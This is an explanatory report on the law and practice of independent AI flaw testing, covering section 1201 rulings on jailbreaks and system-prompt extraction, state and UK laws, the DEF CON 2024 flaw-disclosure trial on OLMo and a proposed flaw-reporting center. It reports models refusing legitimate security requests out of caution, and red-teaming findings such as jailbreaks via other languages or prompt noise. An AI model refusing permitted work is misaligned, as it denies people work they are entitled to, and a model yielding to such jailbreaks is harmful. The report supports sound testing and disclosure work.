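Many chatbots run on a system prompt, hidden instructions that the company writes and the model is trained not to reveal. NTIA argued that a tester who uses a jailbreak to extract this text has circumvented an access control. The Register disagreed, at least on the evidence before her. Still, the comparison with a lock fits this case best, because the refusal may protect a copyrighted work and the tester obtains a copy of it. A refusal to explain how to hide an eating disorder does not protect any text that the company wrote. So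 a tester who only wants to show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice faces less legal risk under section 1201 than one who publishes its hidden instructions.

NTIA also responded to the argument that the terms of service were the real obstacle. It said that breaking a contract may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201, so the statute might still deter some researchers who would accept the contractual risk. This is plausible, but the U.S. Copyright Office again pointed out that nobody had produced a specific example.

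NTIA wanted the exemption to cover tests done without the platform's permission. The Register said this would go dramatically further than past exemptions, which were for people who had lawfully acquired a device or a copy of a work. She would also have had to consider the expense to the company, which pays for the computing behind every answer from a large model. Heavy unauthorized testing might affect its ability to offer the service free or cheaply to everyone else.

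As a fallback, NTIA asked her to interpret the existing security exemption broadly, so that a biased or infringing output could count as a "security flaw or vulnerability". She declined because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption and the evidence might not have been enough. The exemption's limits would have excluded most of these testers anyway.

The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy" and that the research fell outside section 1201.

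Testers were denied an exemption that many of them probably did not need. The Register refused partly because an exemption might wrongly imply that any test outside its terms was illegal. The Register also wrote a detailed opinion that ordinary jailbreak prompts and replacement accounts are unlikely to violate section 1201, which a lawyer can now cite if a company threatens a tester. A court could still agree with NTIA instead, and the opinion does not protect testers from claims under contract law or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

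In the current round, petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026, under the schedule in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office has sorted them into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Any exemption that nobody proposed by August will have to wait for the following round, whose exemptions would start in 2030. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security exemption should remain in place with its existing limits.

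In 2024 Perlmutter encouraged AI researchers to take part in the next round if they could show that section 1201 itself hinders their work. A company's letter threatening a section 1201 claim would be the most useful evidence, since it would also undercut her view that there is little to fear. She suggested that Congress might act too, which would suit the problem better because Congress, unlike the Copyright Office, could write rules about contracts and account suspensions.

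### State laws that regulate developers

State legislatures have been more active than Congress in regulating frontier AI, but their bills focus on developers. Disclose.io, a group that advocates for security researchers, reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026). Four were already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. In general, the bills require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents. Some also require audits. New York and Massachusetts apply their rules only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

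None of the ten creates an offense for researchers or makes them liable for anything. None has a safe harbor either, at least for the researchers Disclose.io had in mind, who use a frontier model to test some other system with its owner's permission. For instance, a hospital might hire a consultant to look for weaknesses in its network, and the consultant might ask Claude to interpret scan results. That is different from testing Claude, but the developer sees similar requests in both cases.

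Disclose.io is concerned that developers' new duties will make them refuse such requests. A Michigan bill lists among its "critical risks" a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model like the one behind a chatbot. This description does not distinguish the hospital's consultant from a criminal. A developer with a documented duty to reduce this risk has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask first whether the user has permission.

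These bills are about disasters. Michigan's threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and California's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the same amount of damage. Disclose.io accepts that no authorized test comes near these figures and that, read literally, the bills don't apply to ordinary security research. But it argues that developers restrict any capability that could in theory lead to such harm, including the ability to find weaknesses in a hospital's network, which is useful to both consultants and attackers.

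Disclose.io labels this claim an inference, and it should be treated as one for now. AI companies were refusing requests that looked like hacking before legislators drafted any of the bills. According to the group, the bills give those refusals a legal rationale and bring them to the attention of company boards. Better evidence would come from sending a model the same legitimate security requests before and after a law took effect, although the developer would probably have changed the model for other reasons in the meantime.

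The California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut measures and one Massachusetts bill cover a model that carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This wording excludes the consultant, who directs the work, but it may not exclude an automated scanner that runs by itself for hours on a job the hospital approved. Connecticut's law avoids this problem by defining a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", so an approved test is not an attack. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states but says that it falls short of a safe harbor, which would forbid the developer to treat an approved test as misuse.

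No state has passed a law of that kind. It would come close to making the technical safe harbor a legal duty, because a company justifies closing a tester's account by treating the test as misuse.

For someone testing the model itself, a refusal is a result, but it may be followed by a suspension. A developer with a legal duty to reduce cyber risk has an extra reason to see 300 attempts to get hacking instructions as an attack. Connecticut's definition might help a tester who aims the model only at their own computers, but it would not help someone who asks a chatbot how to make a toxin to see whether it answers. Under the Michigan bill, "evaluating" a model does not count as deploying it, which shows that the drafters had testing in mind, but this helps a lab with its own model more than an outsider.

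The same laws could also make developers more welcoming to independent testers. A company that has to assess catastrophic risks every year or so would benefit from knowing what those testers have found. But it can get much of that information from evaluators it hires, and it can negotiate confidentiality with them in advance.

### Tests that produce illegal images

Testers can usually keep evidence of bias or dangerous advice, but not of child sexual abuse material, because a successful test produces an image that is illegal to possess. Longpre and colleagues recognized that no company can waive this liability.

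In the UK it is a crime to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the ban as applying in all contexts. Developers and child protection groups therefore could not test directly whether a model would produce the images, and most companies relied on indirect, imperfect methods. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards were failing, the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* argued in November 2025. Lord Hanson, the minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, told the chamber that testers could be prosecuted for images they made during a test, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

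The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child sexual abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

Parliament addressed this in two sections of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, 2026. Ministers may write regulations that give authorized testers a defense to certain offenses. The defense would cover people who investigate whether someone built or adapted a technology to make illegal material, and people who check whether an ordinary product could be used that way. The minister can attach conditions to an authorization and change them, suspend or withdraw the authorization, and charge fees for the process.

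A tester could break the law in many ways. The listed offenses cover not only images of children but also extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent. They include possessing a "paedophile manual", so a tester who gets a chatbot to write advice on abusing children could be at risk from text alone. Requesting a fake intimate image of an adult is also an offense, which suggests that someone could commit it by typing a prompt that the model then refuses.

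The two sections took effect on June 29, 2026, but they only allow ministers to create the defense through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Until then, the old offenses apply to everyone, including the charities the government wanted to help.

Even then, few people will qualify. The UK Government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers, and AISI refers to "a small number of organisations". The Home Office could also authorize its own staff. The Act does not exclude university researchers or freelance testers, but they would have to persuade a minister to authorize them, and the fees and security conditions will favor organizations with staff to handle them. Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on individual authorizations, which the Government considers an administrative matter.

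This is close to the advance review that Longpre and colleagues proposed as one way to protect accounts, except that the government chooses the testers. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned, in its work on journalists and social media, that officials with this power could shut out their critics. That worry is reasonable here too, since a minister might prefer testers who keep quiet about a favored company's failures.

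The case for choosing testers in advance is strongest for flaws that let a model generate child abuse images. If the law protected anyone who acted in good faith, people caught with such images could say that they had been testing a model, and the police would have to disprove it. Many generated images also depict real children. The government's factsheet describes a single web page with links to models that offenders had tuned to reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims.

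The Act also creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying an AI model built or adapted to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Ministers will set the date it takes effect. The offense is aimed at people who tune models for abuse, and the government says it will not criminalize ordinary AI developers. But researchers who collect tuned models to study them would be at risk of prosecution. People have a defense if they prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and the regulations for authorized testers could also cover this offense.

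The regulations will have to specify what happens when an authorized tester makes a mistake, such as storing an image for a day longer than the conditions allow. Ministers may make a breach of conditions an offense punishable by a fine. If the tester also loses the defense, the same breach could lead to prosecution for possessing the image. AISI and the Home Office are to consult child safety groups, companies, police and academics about the conditions and safeguards.

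None of this helps someone who comes across such an image by accident. Suppose a researcher who has no authorization asks an image generator for 500 pictures of families to see which ethnic groups it draws, and one of the results is illegal. Keeping the picture as evidence or attaching it to a report could be a crime. The safest report would probably give only the prompt, the time and the model's name, so reporting forms for AI flaws need a separate procedure for this material.

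British authorization would not protect a tester from other countries' laws, which could matter when the model runs on an American server. HackerOne's 2024 request to the US Justice Department, even if granted, would not protect testers from American laws against abuse images, because it concerned prosecutions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The British plan also permits testing without requiring it. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more when ministers announced the plan. An unwilling developer can still close the account of a charity whose tests break its usage policy, because the plan's legal defense applies to criminal charges, not the company's own rules.

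## Coordinated flaw disclosure and its trial at DEF CON in 2024

Even when a tester has full legal protection, a company can reject their report by saying that the output was an error it expects its model to make. In 2024 Sven Cattell, founder of the AI Village at the DEF CON hacker convention, and Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of the AI company Hugging Face proposed a procedure for settling such disputes. The procedure, coordinated flaw disclosure, extends coordinated vulnerability disclosure to faults that are not security vulnerabilities. That August the AI Village tested much of it on an open model, with 495 participants and cash prizes.

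At the convention, Ghosh said there was no way to report problems such as bias, deepfakes or a model's tendency to reflect a dominant culture. He worried about people without a famous employer. *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him on a small developer who finds a bug in a startup's model: "There is no way to publicly disclose other than posting on Twitter."

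### A model needs a stated purpose before it can have a flaw

Cattell and colleagues judge flaws against the developer's own documentation, so the developer first has to write down the model's intent and scope. Few developers had done so. Model cards, the public documents that describe models, usually gave benchmark scores without saying what the model was for. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) pointed out in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that under this definition such a model cannot have flaws. If the developer never documented a use, a failure at that use does not contradict anything the developer wrote.

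The framework would therefore extend the card with a statement of intent that describes the model's purpose and gives measurable targets where possible. The maker of an image generator might promise that its pictures will be safe for children and free of demographic bias, and that those of people in particular careers will match US demographics. A company selling a malware detector might promise to flag no more than one harmless file in 1,000 and to miss no more than one malicious file in ten. The card would also include a statement of scope listing known problems the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year.

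The card would cover the whole product. A language model may write hate speech when it runs alone, but if the company adds a filter and says the two together block it, anyone who gets hate speech out of the product has found a flaw.

The weakness of coordinated flaw disclosure is that the developer writes the standard for what counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive model card for Llama 2 with a sparse one from the French company Mistral. Mistral had a good reason to promise little, because other companies were meant to build its model into their own systems. But a company without such a reason could do the same and leave testers with almost nothing to report.

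### A disputed report in Hausa

The translator's chatbot refuses in English to explain how to hide an eating disorder but explains it in Hausa. Suppose the company promises in its card that the chatbot refuses at least 95% of requests for help with self-harm, and puts every language except English out of scope. One prompt and its answer would be enough to file a report, but the translator attaches 60 prompts with their answers, describes the fault as systematic, and argues that it contradicts the card.

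The company first checks whether the answers show what the translator claims. Cattell and colleagues want software to do much of this by resending the prompts to the model and recording the results, since a hosted model can change from one day to the next. If 40 of the 60 prompts still produce the advice, nobody has to argue about whether the translator made up the answers.

The company rejects the report anyway. It says Hausa is out of scope, and that the 60 prompts are a biased sample because the translator kept rewording the question until something worked. The complaint about sampling is reasonable, since forty failures among 60 hand-picked prompts don't show how often Hausa speakers who ask in their own words will get the advice. The framework lets a company reject a report on these grounds or ask for more data.

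The framework's "common use" clause addresses the complaint about scope. The company sets a threshold, such as a share of its users or a number of deployments, and checks quarterly, twice a year or annually which unplanned uses have passed it. Those uses go into the card, and testers can then report flaws in them. Suppose the chatbot has 100 million users and 0.5% of them, or 500,000, write in Hausa. A threshold of 1% of users would exclude Hausa, while a threshold of 100,000 users would include it. Cattell and colleagues leave the measure open, although it determines whether small groups' uses are covered. They suggest that an industry coalition or independent body might eventually keep a numbered list of common uses, so that each company would not decide alone.

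The translator appeals to an independent panel, which can ask for the company's data and examine material too sensitive to show the translator. If ordinary requests in Hausa produce the advice a third of the time in the company's logs, the complaint about sampling fails. If the failure rate is one in 5,000, the company can win the dispute without publishing its logs.

Because the card excludes Hausa, the panel also has to decide whether Hausa is a common use, how severe and widespread the harm is, and what technical obstacles the company faces. It can then accept the flaw into the process immediately, suggest a change to a future card, or recommend a stopgap. It can also decide that a flaw outside the card's scope is serious enough to make public. A recognized flaw would get an entry in a proposed catalog, Common Flaws and Exposures, modeled on the CVE catalog.

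Public disclosure of an out-of-scope flaw seems to suit the translator's case. But in the steps as written, the panel weighs the harm only after deciding that the use is common, so it might never consider the harm from a flaw that could badly hurt a few thousand speakers of a small language.

The panel also can't force a company to fix anything. Cattell and colleagues assume companies will cooperate because they want to learn of problems before someone exploits them. They also expect reporters and companies to settle most cases between themselves, as they do with software bugs. That expectation may be optimistic, since people disagree more about bias than about leaked passwords. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* predicted that statistical arguments about a model's intent would lead to longer reviews and a larger backlog.

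### The trial in Las Vegas

At DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to get chatbots from several companies to give bad answers. AI Village acknowledged in *Generative Red Team 3* (2025) that the exercise "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws". At the 2024 event, Generative Red Team 2, participants had to write reports that could persuade a developer to change a model's documentation.

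They tested OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 had paired it with WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful requests and answers. Staff from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization, acted as the company.

Any DEF CON attendee could join the trial. In AI Village's *A series of firsts!*, a software developer from Scotland describes walking in without registering and getting started. Everyone was invited to test, and anyone can download the OLMo model, so the trial can't show whether fear of lawsuits or account bans keeps people from reporting flaws.

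McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that the 495 participants filed 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Most of these authors, who include Cattell and Ghosh, work for the two organizations that judged the reports, so the paper is largely the organizers' own assessment.

### What a report had to prove

Under the AI Village's *Rubric*, the judges graded each report on whether the behavior violated the model card, whether a published test had already covered it, and whether the evidence was sound. The ideal report showed a violation in an area that no published test had covered. A tester could also challenge an existing result, but the judges would want stronger proof. The AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* simplified these criteria to one rule, that the judges would pay for a report if it led to a change in the documentation.

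Any language model fails sometimes, so a single bad answer proved little. The judges set no fixed level of statistical significance, but on the first day they told participants to quote the claim they were disputing and compare the failure rate it stated with the rate they had observed. By that evening they also wanted at least 20 different prompts.

Suppose the card states that the model refuses 95% of toxic questions. If that is true, a tester who sends 20 typical toxic questions will see one failure on average, and four or more only about 1.6% of the time. Four failures would be fairly good evidence against the card, as long as the tester chose the questions before seeing the answers. A tester who tries 300 questions and submits the worst 20 has shown very little. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the questions that OLMo had handled properly.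 Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match the data.

In practice, 20 prompts were often too few. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Dustin Farley describes running 20 prompts 25 times each and submitting the results, but the judges asked for more data. He eventually concluded that a solid case needed at least 100 different prompts.

Farley had reported web vulnerabilities before but knew little about AI. On the first day he and many others submitted jailbreaks that worked on a prompt or two, but the judges did not think these were enough to change the card. After half a day, the judges changed the payments. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced that the main bounty would rise tenfold to $500, and that a new $50 bounty would reward a single prompt that violated the card. The judges reconsidered every report and paid more than 20 of the small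 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then stopped accepting jailbreaks for the $50 bounty, because people could mass-produce them.

McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports they accepted in total, but if the $7,400 included the first 20 or so small bounties, at most 12 of the 200 reports can have earned $500. Farley filed at least 11 reports and won bounties for nine, two of them $500 each. Including a $1,000 prize for the best body of work, he made $2,350, nearly a third of everything the organizers paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

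Even if nobody else filed twice, about 300 participants did not file a report under their own names. Some were surely just curious, and others may have found nothing. But they had free equipment, cash prizes and judges in the same room, so the work of writing a report probably deterred some of them.

### Where the judging broke down

McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a scientific paper that needs a small peer review. To handle 200 reports in a weekend, they fully reviewed only those that passed quicker checks. Most reports went back to their authors at the first check, usually because the report gave one example of a known type of failure instead of showing a pattern.

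While reading the reports, the judges discovered that the event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than they had expected. When it caught a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse rather than inserting a fixed refusal itself, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Participants could not see this setting, and many of their reports reflected it directly or indirectly. The trial's jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence about how OLMo would behave with the filter set up as its makers intended. The error also supports the framework's requirement for a card that covers the whole product, since even the people playing the company had misunderstood what they were offering.

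The judges also had to decide which answers were harmful, though the same answer could be fine for a curious user and dangerous for a malicious one, and laws and taboos differ between countries. They could consult legal experts at the event, and they suspect they managed partly because the hackers had such similar experience. A company with millions of customers would get reports about medicine, religion and local law from people with very different backgrounds. McGregor and colleagues advise a company that can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting it and training the model to refuse it.

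The organizers had planned for independent experts to settle disputes between participants and the judges, who played the company. McGregor and colleagues describe no case that reached such a panel. Instead, volunteers acting on the participants' behalf helped them talk through problems with the judges, and participants revised their reports until the judges accepted them or time ran out. Farley got one late report accepted for $50 by explaining it in person, but lost another because he had left out the statistics and had no time to add them. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without this process. But it was negotiation with the company, so independent review, the framework's most distinctive part, remains largely untested. The translator, writing to a company from another country, would have no chance to explain a report in person and no volunteers to help.

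For a future online version, McGregor and colleagues would give participants a tool for labeling each answer as safe or unsafe, which they consider the most valuable single addition. They would also offer a report template, clearer instructions, better testing software and a public list of successful reports to show newcomers what a good one looks like.

They also recommend a reputation system like the one at Bugcrowd, the bounty platform that handled the reports, which filters people by their past success. This would reduce the workload, but past success on such platforms is mostly with security bugs. Reports at DEF CON were most often rejected for treating an AI flaw like a security bug, so the filter could let in the people who need the most retraining and keep out a first-time reporter with an unusual finding.

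The AI Village later identified another problem with the card, that the tests behind it could be wrong. If a faulty test gives a model credit for refusing requests that it actually answers, the card overstates how reliably the model refuses, and an outsider has to show that the test is wrong before anyone will see a flaw. For the next event, in 2025, the organizers planned to pay people to find errors in the tests. According to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, Cattell said in DEF CON's report on the 2024 convention that public testing of AI models was "not possible" because their documentation was fragmented and the tests in it were inadequate.

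### Legal advice, and flaws the trial could miss

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single report. He first earned a bounty for an ordinary jailbreak. In his CSET account, *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he writes that he then talked to an organizer and realized that his real target was the model card. The card did not mention legal advice, so he asked OLMo about laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation". OLMo summarized the bill and gave it a number.

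His first report had eight prompts. The judges told him he was close but needed 20, so he wrote 12 more. They then added a warning to the card that the model may accidentally give professional advice, and that this advice is no substitute for a qualified professional.

An ordinary bounty program would probably have rejected this flaw because no attacker was involved, no data leaked, and the user was asking for help with an ordinary task. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers, for example, excludes hallucinations. The flaw qualified at DEF CON because the model card claimed that OLMo supported all common uses, which the judges could read as including legal advice.

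It was already known, however. Lawyers had submitted court filings with cases invented by chatbots, and the organizers had encouraged participants to look for ideas in a database of such incidents. Ai2 also had other documentation, which participants did not see, that ruled out legal advice. So the trial is good evidence that judging a model against its documentation admits flaws that security programs exclude, but much weaker evidence that the method uncovers flaws nobody has thought of. The AI Village says that participants found "novel model failures", and McGregor and colleagues report jailbreaks that Ai2's safety program had not accounted for, but a new jailbreak is still a familiar kind of flaw.

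The organizers had also made the card easy to contradict by deliberately leaving out details and making claims that McGregor and colleagues call "intentionally lofty and unachievable". These claims were stronger than those a company with lawyers would make.

The remedy for the legal advice also took little work, because the judges changed the model card but not the model. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. That seems doubtful, since someone who doesn't check whether a court case exists is unlikely to read a model card. The warning does help companies that are deciding whether to build a legal product on OLMo.

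McGregor and colleagues would go further and have developers list the uses they have shown to be safe, with all others presumed off limits, probably alongside a list of forbidden uses. This would give users a more accurate picture of the model, but testers could report fewer flaws, because a failure at an unlisted use would no longer contradict the model card. Such a failure could be reported only under the common-use clause, which the trial did not test because the card already claimed every common use.

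The choice of participants and tools also steered the reports toward familiar flaws. Farley recalls that the website offered four categories (harmful language, malicious use, misinformation and privacy) with sample prompts for each. The organizers also invited "something new" but listed it last among strategies ordered from easy to hard. The vast majority of reports concerned the content filter. Hackers like getting past filters, and a fixed list of flaw types might have produced much the same reports.

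The trial's requirements kept out several other kinds of flaw:

- Flaws in other languages. Shea-Blymyer's first jailbreak used Japanese and Korean, which the judges had trouble grading, and on the second day they accepted only reports in English. The translator's report would have failed under this rule, however good the statistics.
- Flaws that develop over a long conversation. The website took one prompt at a time, so nobody using it could check whether OLMo would gradually come to agree with a user's delusions.
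- Rare failures that are unacceptable even once. A single prompt could earn $50 at the trial if it was not a jailbreak, but the $500 bounty required a pattern.

The demand for statistics was still reasonable for most reports, because without it single examples would have overwhelmed the judges. The evidence also made some reports more useful. After one of Farley's reports, the judges added to the model card that random noise in a prompt could cut OLMo's refusals of malicious requests from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%. A company using the model can learn far more from this than from a screenshot.

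Statistical tests could not settle a report when the model card made no claim about the behavior. The Scottish developer noticed that one instruction at the end of a prompt sometimes made OLMo give seven or eight answers in one reply, occasionally including both a refusal and forbidden instructions. This also happened with harmless questions, so it was not just a side effect of the jailbreak the developer was testing. The developer thought it was very odd but not necessarily a violation of the card, and added it to a report about the jailbreak. The judges promised to take a second look after they had rested.

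## The 2025 proposal for standard flaw reports and a coordination center

At DEF CON, participants had one model to report on and could argue with the judges in person. In March 2025, 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy proposed a reporting system for people who have neither advantage, such as someone who finds a flaw that several companies' products share and knows nobody at any of them. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel list 24 organizations whose affiliates helped write the proposal. The list includes Google, Microsoft, the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. A listing means that someone with ties to the organization took part, and doesn't commit the organization to anything.

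The proposal grew out of a 2024 workshop whose participants, according to Carnegie Mellon University, called for standard reports, disclosure programs and better ways to share information about flaws. In an April 2025 talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) compared AI testers with security researchers, who have legal protection, platforms that handle their reports, and often payment. Google alone paid them $12 million in 2024. Longpre said people who find other AI flaws usually email a single company, post on social media before somebody else gets the credit, or keep quiet because they don't know where to report them. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, he adds that fear of bans or prosecution keeps some flaws secret. He gave no numbers on how often these things happen, so his account is best read as an informed impression.

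### Filling in the report

The form has fields for the system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it breaks. Tags help the recipient decide what to fix first. When the flaw concerns what a model writes, Longpre and Appel also recommend measuring how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. Software fills in some fields, and the reporter can skip others.

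Suppose a pharmacist worries about what a chatbot tells people who take warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding when combined with ibuprofen. The pharmacist writes 200 differently worded questions from warfarin users with headaches or sore knees, and asks each one in a new conversation. In 14 of the 200, the chatbot says ibuprofen is fine. That is a failure rate of 7%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) of about 4% to 11%.

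| Field | What the pharmacist enters | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The chatbot's name, the version shown in the app, the free plan | Test the same product, with its filters and hidden instructions, instead of the bare model |
| Time | June 3, 14:00 to 17:30 UTC | Work out which version was running |
| Description | The chatbot tells people on warfarin that they can take ibuprofen | Send the report to staff who know about medicines |
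| Steps to reproduce | All 200 questions and answers, with the 14 dangerous answers marked | Ask the questions again and check the marking |
| Policy broken | The company's published promise to warn users about dangerous drug combinations | Accept the flaw without first debating what the chatbot ought to do |
| Tags | Medical advice; physical harm; no attacker needed; may affect other models | Rank the report and find similar ones |
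| Frequency | 14 of 200, or 7% (interval 4% to 11%) | Estimate how many users are at risk, and later check the repair |

The frequency field is the most useful one in this example. If 10,000 people a month ask the chatbot about warfarin and painkillers, the interval implies between 400 and 1,100 dangerous answers. This assumes that real users word their questions roughly as the pharmacist did, which only the company can check. The interval also assumes that the 200 trials were independent. If the pharmacist had asked 20 questions ten times each, all 14 failures might have come from two oddly worded questions, and the interval would be much too narrow.

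The company can also use the same numbers to check its repair. Suppose it changes the model and all 200 questions now get safe answers. A chatbot that still failed 1% of the time would pass the whole set about 13% of the time, so this result is encouraging but doesn't prove the flaw is fixed. The company should also write new questions, because a hurried change may fix only the ones in the report.

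Tags are less useful if companies disagree about what they mean. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks by unpublished rubrics, so one developer might give its highest severity rating to a jailbreak that another considers minor. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. To create a similar scale for medical advice, companies would have to agree on, for example, whether a 7% chance of a dangerous answer about a common drug is worse than a 0.1% chance of a lethal one.

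### What developers would have to offer

A good report form is of little use if a company has no way to receive it. Longpre and Appel want each developer to run a dedicated program with a reporting interface, where testers can submit anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address. Bugcrowd, which sells such programs, makes the same complaint.

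The program would publish a policy that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security, sets rules of engagement, and exempts people who follow them from liability. The proposal also outlines bounties for flaws outside security. The pharmacist's report would qualify under the policy's scope, but many AI bug bounties would have rejected it.

The legal promise would apply "if there is no evidence" that the tester broke the rules. That is a better default than the clauses that let companies alone decide whether a tester acted in good faith, because a company that wants to sue would need some evidence of a violation. Some rules are vague enough, though, that a company could find evidence if it tried. The announcement mentions only legal action, but *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that the authors also want protection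 from punitive account bans.

The pharmacist may need that second protection even after reporting anonymously. The form contains 200 exact questions and the hours in which the pharmacist asked them, so anyone with access to the company's logs could find the account in minutes. Removing those details would make the flaw much harder to reproduce. Anonymity can keep a tester's name from the public and from the staff who sort reports, but on a hosted chatbot it can't do much more unless the company promises not to trace the account.

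Anonymous testers are also harder to pay, and they can't build up a record of good reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who proposed a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks in August 2026, would check the identity of everyone who submits one. This makes sense for someone who has a working method for getting weapons instructions, but it seems excessive for the pharmacist. A program could accept anonymous reports and ask for identification only when the contents are dangerous.

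### Whom the center would notify

The proposal's most ambitious idea is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone who can help with the flaw. Longpre and Appel list data providers, system developers, hosting services, app developers, distribution platforms and government agencies, in no particular order. Who hears about a flaw would depend on its type, and the public would be told last, after a delay.

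Longpre gives two examples of flaws that could affect several companies. A universal jailbreak might work on Meta's downloadable Llama models and on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so all four companies should hear about it. A data poisoning attack, in which someone plants corrupted material in training data, might also concern the data's suppliers and companies such as Cursor and Perplexity, which build products on other companies' models.

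In the warfarin case, the center would notify the chatbot's developer first. If the chatbot were a pharmacy chain's app running on another company's model, the center would notify both companies, since the chain could add a warning within a day while the model's developer worked on retraining. The center would probably also tell other developers, because models that learned from similar data often share flaws. Each developer could test its own model with the pharmacist's 200 questions, which would take little work.

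Finding every affected company would be hard. Companies often build models into their products without telling the public, as Longpre and Appel acknowledge, so no outsider has a full list. The model's developer knows its paying customers and could forward the warning to them, but it wouldn't know who had downloaded an open model.

For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the disclosure delay and help handle requests for more time. The announcement doesn't set a number of days, whereas CERT/CC has a 45-day rule. This would let the center treat jailbreaks differently from harmful answers to everyday questions, as Transluce does. The pharmacist's report should probably go public within days.

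Stanford HAI describes the center as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and what developers did about them, so the pharmacist could see whether anyone had acted. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets emphasize the value of collecting and analyzing flaws in one place. If five companies each received one complaint about drug interactions, each might dismiss it as a stray error, but a center with all five complaints could see a pattern.

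In April 2025 the team was building a prototype website for the form and talking with partners about a pilot of the center. This effort led to a working system, FLARE-AI, which appeared in July 2026. It delivers reports to only a few organizations so far, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

### Keeping unrepaired flaws secret

Telling more companies about a flaw makes a leak more likely. If a jailbreak works on 12 companies' models, the center has to trust the staff of all 12, any of whom might leak the method before the other companies are ready.

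Telling one company and then publishing is worse for the other 11. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose notifying every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. But a shared embargo tends to last as long as the slowest company needs. If each of the 12 independently has a 90% chance of finishing within 90 days, there is only a 28% chance that all of them will. A center that extended the deadline whenever a company asked would rarely publish on schedule, and the flaw would get harder to keep secret every week. The center would do better to grant extensions only in exceptional cases and publish on the agreed date even if a few companies were late.

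Downloadable models remain a problem whatever the disclosure deadline. Meta can release a safer version of Llama, but it can't change the copies people already have. For those copies, delaying disclosure mainly gives the businesses that run them time to add filters.

The center's own files could also attract thieves. In October 2023, cybersecurity experts objected to a similar plan in the draft EU Cyber Resilience Act, which would have made software publishers report unpatched vulnerabilities to government agencies within 24 hours of exploitation. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), they warned that dozens of agencies would have a live database of unpatched software, a "tempting target" for attackers, and that governments might use it for spying. Leaving out technical details wouldn't fully solve this, because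 a skilled person who knows only that a vulnerability exists can often work out the rest. The experts wanted companies to report only after a fix was public, and a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attacks.

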